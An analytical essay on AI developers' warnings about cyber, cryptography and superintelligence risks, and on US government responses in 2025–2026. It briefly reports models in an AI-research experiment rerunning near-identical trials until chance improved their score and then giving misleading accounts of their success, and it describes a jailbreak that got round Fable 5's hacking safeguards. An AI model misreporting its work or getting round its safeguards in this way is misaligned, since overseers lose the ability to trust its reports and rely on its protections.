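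Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought most of this evidence together in June, and its answer depends on which half of an attack is considered. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos was than earlier models at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose in May to more than three times their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also brought a lot of money into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising an already publicised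 flaw is easier than finding an unknown one, but AISLE's result suggests that Mythos was less unusual than the announcement implied.

This largely explains why well-informed people disagreed. Stenberg and Schneier were judging how well Mythos found flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that Mythos was no better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. Anthropic was mainly worried about exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had been most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and outside tests support the company best on this point. But the headline claim was about thousands of flaws, so Anthropic bears some of the blame for the confusion.

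David Sacks, who has accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side", according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins. He may have had no better information than anyone else, but he had political reasons to keep calling the warnings exaggerated. The Trump administration was worried enough to block access to Mythos for part of June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials became interested after companies with early access warned them that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. If so, customers who had used the model helped persuade the officials.

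### The attacks of autumn 2026

Evidence about attackers had also improved by the autumn. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, a trade publication, the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

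The centre defends British networks and has no model to promote, so its evidence is stronger than Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaign. It suggests that attackers benefit mainly by using familiar techniques more often, not that they had obtained anything like an automated way to produce unknown exploits. Cheap open models can't do everything that Mythos can, but an attacker who finds an easily exploited weakness doesn't need a more expensive method. The illegal resale of access is more worrying for developers, because checking customers is pointless if the customers sell their accounts.

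The claim of catastrophe has the least support. In April Anthropic wrote that if these capabilities spread to people who would misuse them, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Sceptics replied that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos on several tests, and no catastrophe had followed. Epoch answered that the version of Mythos given to Anthropic's partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Epoch expected that wide access to that version would have forced software makers to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. That would be serious and expensive, but well short of mass harm.

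The absence of a disaster does not show that the warning was false, because the warning led people to act. Mozilla and other partners fixed hundreds of flaws before attackers could use them, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start may have been all such defenders needed. Comparing software that defenders had scanned with software they had neglected might help distinguish a successful warning from a false alarm. In April, Schneier and Lie worried about factory control systems and medical device software, which early access did little to protect. If Mythos-like models are as dangerous as Anthropic feared, attacks on these systems should increase most as the models spread.

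### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps messages and payments secret by relying on mathematical problems that an attacker cannot solve in a reasonable time. A weakness in the mathematics affects everyone who uses the method, and they may need years to replace it, whereas Mozilla can repair a flaw in Firefox with an update.

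The companies named no algorithm, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers and based on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to switch their systems to those standards several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

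Other people can't examine the result, but governments have. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cyber agency, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is much better evidence than Anthropic could offer in April for most of the flaws it reported, since the agency has its own experts and no obvious reason to flatter two American companies.

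If anything, the companies sounded calmer than the government. They first reported the weaknesses privately. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read their statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two American notices of 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The two notices could be consistent if, for example, only a few states had the resources to use the weaknesses.

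As far as outsiders can tell, this warning was not inflated. The discovery is also the best example so far of one that could do enormous damage in the wrong hands, although the companies and both governments say it has not done so yet. Its value did not need to be advertised to governments, because intelligence agencies have always wanted to break codes, and a private report of a working result would interest them far more than an essay about superintelligence.

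The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, and they defended the research by saying that American laboratories are not the only ones doing it and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The NSA both protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes, so it may have made the reported request to keep the weaknesses from criminals and rival states, or to keep them for its own use.

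## Superintelligence forecasts and the claim of decisive advantage

British officials could confirm the cryptographic weaknesses because a mathematical attack either works or doesn't. Warnings about superintelligence, however, are forecasts. They usually claim that AI is improving very quickly and that a state with much better AI than its rivals would dominate them permanently. Critics say company leaders exaggerate the speed of progress to raise money. A defence ministry should care mostly about the claim of dominance, because rapid progress that every country shared would give none of them an advantage.

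### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The forecasts came from his own published predictions and from a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though Todd thinks only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

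| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
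| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median AI researcher in late 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Todd had expected more than most of the panel on both tests, so the typical forecast was even further off. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and the result suits his March 2025 argument that progress would be fast. But he also reports his own failures. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a maths problem by the end of 2027, and he may have been too optimistic about revenue.

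Other forecasters did better in 2025. Epoch AI found that the median answers to one survey were mostly close to the actual results. Respondents expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the best score was 40.7%. The exception was a test of hacking ability, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%. Much of the surprise in mathematics therefore came in 2026.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher on company leaders. By August, four of its five settled forecasts had missed. The misses included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably the most likely to fail. It also counts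 a late success as a miss, while Todd's rule of thumb treats a similar delay as a small error.

The size of the error in these forecasts depends on whether the delay is fixed or grows with the length of the forecast. A fixed delay of up to a year hardly matters to a government planning for the 2030s. But if the leaders' timescales are too short by a factor of up to three, superintelligence forecast in four years could take twelve. Eighteen months of forecasts are not enough to show which kind of delay applies.

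Even a perfect record on these questions would be weak evidence that a forecaster is right about superintelligence. Forecasters can extend past trends in test scores and revenue and then check the results, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so they have no earlier case to work from. Effects on the world can also lag far behind test scores. Most of the forecasters who underestimated the scores correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Sceptics' forecasts are no more trustworthy, since the researchers who expected the maths problem to take until 2054 were also experts.

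### AI that speeds up AI research

Most forecasts of superintelligence within a few years rely on a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. The most detailed look at this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data and took no payment.

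They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The company's index of test scores grew 1.9 times as fast as it had in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the tests give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

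Anthropic described AI's effect on its research more modestly in public than in private, which is the opposite of threat inflation. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, a company may have its own reasons to stay below a threshold if crossing it would bring extra duties.

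Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress requires far more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the total. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour as well as computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

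rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, improving methods twice as fast takes four times as much labour, and three times as fast takes nine. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas first, so Cotra thinks the speed-up may now have to be about tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally estimate it at about twelvefold. If each gain helps to produce the next, then by simple extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

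The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, and employees do not reliably judge their own productivity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds a similar extrapolation alarming, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that researchers could hit an unexpected bottleneck.

A direct test of AI as a researcher produced much less impressive results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. After an adjustment for speed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly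 identical runs until chance produced a better score, then gave misleading accounts of their success. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still couldn't match its method.

One paper is a narrow test, and its result is compatible with METR's. AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. But runaway progress probably requires AI that can replace them or come close to it, because otherwise people would still limit the pace.

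Google has described AI's contribution to its own AI development in two rather different ways. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work with people still involved. On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process ran on its own.

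Both accounts may be accurate. The October report covered the overall pace of research, and AI can help with design and debugging without changing that pace much. Google also released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon. But Google's incentives differ between the two accounts, since a finding of rapid self-improvement could lead to burdensome precautions in a safety report but makes the products sound impressive in a newspaper interview. An official who read only the interview would probably overestimate what Google had measured.

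### From a lead to dominance

Even if the fastest forecasts are right, lasting dominance still requires one side to get very capable AI first, keep its lead, and turn that lead into military power, all before its rivals can respond.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, collects and attacks several versions of the claim that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, depicts officials asking whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattacks. Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and their co-authors thought states would rush to be first. None of these people ran a frontier developer at the time, so companies with models to sell aren't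 the only ones making the claim. But Anthropic also called for a decisive lead in its Mythos announcement.

Lindsay, a political scientist, thinks that companies and defence contractors both profit from such stories. He also puts the chance that one system will exceed human abilities in all areas by 2041 at approximately zero. His short essay doesn't justify that much confidence, and he admits that it can't cover the questions fully. His objections about war are better, and they would matter even if he were wrong about the technology.

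Reaching superintelligence first matters most if it arrives all at once. According to *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, fourteen Google DeepMind researchers expect a series of breakthroughs instead, and define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They add that "runaway acceleration cannot be ruled out". If they are right about the breakthroughs, one country could lead in code-breaking and another in robotics, without either having a decisive advantage.

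The best argument that a lead would last is the compounding Cotra describes, though Cotra applies it to research, not war. If AI makes progress ten times as fast, a rival six months behind is missing five years of progress at the old rate. But the rival's research may accelerate as well, and its spies may steal the leader's model. Recent leads have been short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first tested version of Mythos on one simulated network within weeks. That is only weak evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research, but it doesn't suggest that a small lead grows by itself.

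Lindsay mainly objects to the idea that intelligence turns directly into military power. Military planners describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing information, but Lindsay argues that people still have to judge what is worth fighting for. He also calls war "a costly bargaining process". An enemy that cares enough about the outcome may keep fighting against much better technology, as the Taliban did for twenty years.

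The point about judgement is the weaker of the two. A general who can read every enemy message has a huge advantage even if the general still makes all the decisions. The cryptographic discoveries suggest that AI might provide something close to that access, and breaking codes doesn't require robots. Other kinds of military power do depend on the physical world, where AI is much less capable. In *Import AI 483*, Clark (2026) reports a test of 60 simulated robot tasks in which the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 21.67%. AI could still design weapons for people to build, but manufacturing them would take time that rivals could use.

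A monopoly on a powerful weapon does not always let a state dominate its rivals. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but in those years the Soviet Union consolidated its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Believers in decisive advantage could reply that superintelligence, unlike the bomb, might help its owner stop rivals from catching up, for example by disabling their data centres. But rivals who believed this would have a strong reason to attack first, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects such sabotage. Several rivals also already have nuclear weapons. To dominate them, a state would need confidence that almost none of those weapons could reach it, and nobody has shown how AI would provide that confidence.

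Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole argument only a 24% chance, but a defence ministry would still be foolish to ignore it.

### Relying on the speaker

Researchers could test the biological warnings in a laboratory and the cyber warnings on a simulated network, but they can't test whether superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage in a war against one without it, because superintelligence doesn't exist. War games are a poor substitute because their designers must first decide what the AI can do.

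Officials have to rely on the authority of whoever gives the warning. The head of a frontier developer probably knows more than officials do about next year's models. But that knowledge doesn't extend to how wars end or how a nuclear power would react to falling behind. An official who is impressed by the technical forecast may accept the strategic one too. Kissinger, by contrast, knew a great deal about war but little about machine learning.

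Readers must take even the measurable part of the argument on trust as long as Anthropic withholds the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Findings also lose their qualifications as they spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's estimate as a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim was about well-defined tasks.

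Governments could test one part of the argument, that AI-driven research makes leads last, before superintelligence exists. If it does, the gap between the best developer and its competitors should widen as research accelerates. An agency could track that gap by giving the same difficult tests to every major developer's models, including Chinese ones.

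## What governments did after the warnings

Officials who cannot test a company's forecast about superintelligence still have to decide how to treat the company. According to premise 3 of the advertisement argument, they respond with patronage. If so, warnings should bring a developer money, privileged access and legal protection. If officials mainly see a danger to contain, warnings should bring restrictions, delays and threats. If officials judge the technology for themselves, their actions should depend on what the models can do, regardless of who has warned about them.

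The best evidence comes from the United States, because most of the leading developers are American and many of the relevant documents are public. The timing of government actions proves little, since by 2026 developers were warning of catastrophe almost constantly. The reasons officials wrote down are better evidence, though they are not always the real ones.

| Date | Government action | Support or control | Main reason in the documents and reporting |
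|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | Control | The dangers that developers and others had warned about |
| July 2025 | Pentagon agreements with four developers | Support | Usefulness to the armed forces |
| March 2026 | Supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic | Control | A quarrel over contract terms and public criticism |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump's executive order | Mostly control, but voluntary | Cyber abilities, after Anthropic announced Mythos |
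| 5 June 2026 | National security memorandum | Mostly support | Foreign competition and reliance on single suppliers |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Control | A way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| Late June 2026 | Hold on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Control | Fear of similar cyber risks |

### From reporting rules to defence contracts

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 matched the developers' warnings more closely than anything the government did later. The order counted a model as risky if it could evade human control through deception, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anyone training such a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the government about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Training on that scale would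 take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform a million billion operations a second, so the rule applied only to very rich companies. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Biden's 2023 order placed duties on AI developers but gave them no money. He imposed the duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Support came a year later, in October 2024, when he issued a memorandum telling defence and intelligence agencies to make more use of AI. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office.

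By mid-July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. This is the sort of patronage premise 3 predicts, but the sums were small for these companies. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year for two years, and seven months later the company raised $30 billion from investors in a single round.

The Pentagon also knew Claude from using it, so its officials didn't need Anthropic's essays to judge whether it was useful. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and Anthropic says its government customers had only praised the model's performance.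 Anthropic's policy for defence users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

### Did the companies that warned most get more?

All four of these agreements had the same ceiling, although the companies that signed them had warned to very different degrees. Anthropic warned the most, while xAI as a company said nothing publicly about extreme risks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

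xAI is not a perfect example of a silent company, because Musk has put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, and two of xAI's co-founders signed the 2023 extinction statement. Meta is a better one, and it did not get one of these agreements. But Meta had been giving its models away, so the Pentagon could use them without paying Meta. Identical ceilings may also mean only that officials used a standard contract, and a ceiling is not the same as money spent.

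Still, the comparison counts against the idea that a company gains by warning more than its competitors. It is weaker evidence against a broader version of premise 3, in which warnings persuade officials that AI in general is powerful and every developer then benefits. If a few companies' warnings had convinced the Pentagon, xAI could have benefited without issuing any.

But that broader version makes premise 4 less plausible. A company that warns risks frightening its customers and inviting regulation, while its competitors get the same contracts without taking those risks. An executive interested only in defence money would do better to keep quiet and let others warn.

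### How Anthropic became a "supply chain risk"

The Pentagon expelled Anthropic, the company that had warned most. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control. A company trying to impress an army would be unlikely to volunteer this, since it is nearly the opposite of warning that a model can do too much.

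On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under a law that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

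The government's reasons are unusually well documented because Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in her 27 August ruling that the whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms of service, questioned how the military had used its technology, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it.

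Amodei's January 2026 essay, which warned about AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons, is in the government's file on the case. Anthropic's public warnings therefore have a documented connection to what the government did to it, but the warnings that mattered were about how the Pentagon might misuse AI. They annoyed officials and do not seem to have persuaded them of Claude's value, which Hegseth already accepted.

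A federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government on a parallel designation made under a different law. In April it refused to suspend that designation, referring to the need to secure "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting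 in court arguments* (2026) reported. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering its options, including a review by the full court.

The two courts disagree about whether the Pentagon was retaliating, but neither treats a claim about dangerous capabilities as the cause of the designation. The majority worried that Claude might refuse to work. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which is many times the maximum value of the 2025 agreement.

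### Officials want Mythos

Five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at attacking software. Relations improved quickly. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration at the White House. Judge Lin cited press reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using the model around then. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that the White House was looking for ways to let agencies use Mythos despite its own ban.

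The episode is some of the best evidence for premise 3. A government that had said of Anthropic's technology "We don't need it, we don't want it" was seeking it within two months, and the only obvious change was that Anthropic had revealed a dangerous ability. But Anthropic had also let officials use the model, and large companies with early access had told officials it was a threat to critical infrastructure. The announcement probably got Mythos noticed sooner, but it is much harder to say how long officials would have stayed interested if the model had disappointed them.

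Officials also began to consider restrictions. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that the White House was studying an order under which developers would release new models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows that it works and is acceptably safe. A similar rule for AI would have been a drastic change for an administration that had promised not to hold the technology back.

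Hassett named Mythos as the first model such a system would have to handle. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic's announcement spurred officials to speed up work they had already begun. One of Axios' sources similarly said that a plan for the Pentagon to test models predated Mythos' release. Meanwhile, the administration was pressing for federal agencies to get Mythos so they could test government systems with it. The same officials therefore wanted to use the model and to keep it off the open market, and saw no contradiction in this.

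### The order and the memorandum of June 2026

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was much weaker than Hassett's idea. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before other trusted partners receive it, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

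An earlier draft of the order had allowed the government 90 days. Some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, who had left the White House in March, persuaded Trump to postpone the order and withdrew his objections once the period came down to 30 days. This softening looks like ordinary lobbying, since Sacks objected to controls that he thought would harm the industry.

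The order does not mention Mythos or any other model, but the Brennan Center says the release of Mythos was part of the motive. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a House Republican Policy Committee summary for members of Congress, also cites an article about the model's risks. This is fairly good evidence that the order was connected to Anthropic's announcement, although officials had seen the model itself by then.

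Developers had been warning about biological weapons since 2023 and about superintelligence for longer, but the order's tests cover neither. Researchers quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* wanted the government to test for chemical and biological dangers too, and to include models that companies use only internally. The narrow scope suggests officials responded to an ability they had seen demonstrated and ignored warnings about less certain ones. But hacking is also the danger with the most obvious use to an intelligence agency, so we can't tell from the order whether the demonstration or that usefulness mattered more.

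The order offers companies little money. It asks the White House budget office whether existing grant programmes could support people who develop AI tools for finding software flaws, including those who don't work for a frontier developer.

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum that gave companies much more. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", and to plan secure computing centres for running them. Agencies must also offer to help developers protect their technology, which can include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet employees, improving data centre security, and providing technical support like that given to arms makers. This help looks a lot like what Anthropic wanted in March 2025, when it asked for closer links with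 intelligence agencies because it feared foreign theft.

Of the government actions in the record, the memorandum is the clearest case of patronage and the one least influenced by the warnings. It justifies faster adoption by the progress of foreign competitors and by AI's value to the military and intelligence agencies. The risks it discusses are mostly to military users, such as a supplier switching off a system that soldiers depend on. It requires agencies to have contracts that prevent this, buy from several suppliers, and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. These conditions seem to come directly from the dispute with Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported on 6 May that the memorandum would require multiple suppliers and respect for the military chain of command.

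### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos 5 model with safeguards against hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that, under export-control law, it could no longer give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everybody.

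In the letter, which Reuters obtained for *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. He did not explain how, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, and the Harvard essay doubts that it applied, because a person abroad who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never gets a copy of the model.

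Officials told Anthropic that the problem was a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the trick essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that Fable found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities in the demonstration the company reviewed. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that Amazon researchers discovered the jailbreak and had also used it to produce code demonstrating an attack. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

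Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". By the government's own account, then, it acted because of what the model could do. Kessler also said that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision.

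According to Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, yet the government left GPT-5.5 on the market. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. One explanation for the different treatment is that Anthropic had persuaded officials that its own model was unusually dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who said that this is what happens "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release". Others thought the government was punishing Anthropic again.

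There was also a technical reason to treat Fable differently. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so someone who found a broader way around its safeguards might have gained abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. Anthropic had said perfect protection against jailbreaks was probably impossible. An official who believed its claims about Mythos could reasonably have found this alarming.

If Girnus is right, the order supports premise 2, that officials read warnings as evidence of what a model can do. In that case it also counts against premise 3, because officials believed the warnings and Anthropic lost its two best products.

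The government relented in stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI said that the government had asked it to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and that only a small group of vetted partners would get the model for now. Leicht and Phillips-Robins attribute the request to fear of similar cyber risks. The delay makes it less likely that officials acted in June only out of hostility to Anthropic, since OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon.

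Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that his department had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

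### Officials who reject the warnings

While the administration was restricting models, some of its most senior members kept dismissing the larger fears about AI, which Trump has called a "HOAX". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Jacob Coxon's extinction warning as a "doom loop" in September. At the time, the Pentagon was in court defending its exclusion of Anthropic and had orders to adopt frontier models as fast as it could.

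Such officials can reasonably value AI while rejecting these warnings. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's network is useful whether or not a much later model might escape human control, and a defence official who accepted the extinction warning would have to justify the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI. Warnings of extinction therefore seem to have done very little to attract military support, and when a warning did influence the Trump administration, it was about hacking.

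### Control and patronage together

Critics reasonably reply that governments often support the same companies they restrict. Governments rescued large banks in 2008 and then imposed stricter rules on them, in both cases because the banks had become too important to fail. On this view, export controls show that the state considers a company strategically important and will not let it collapse or fall into foreign hands.

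Some of the record fits this well. Hegseth threatened to expel Anthropic and, in the same meeting, to declare it essential. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that the Pentagon could not easily have stopped sooner. The June settlement also tied the company more closely to the government. According to Spencer Fane's analysis, Anthropic agreed to give the government early access to its frontier models, take part in the new clearinghouse for software flaws, and set aside computing power for joint research with the government.

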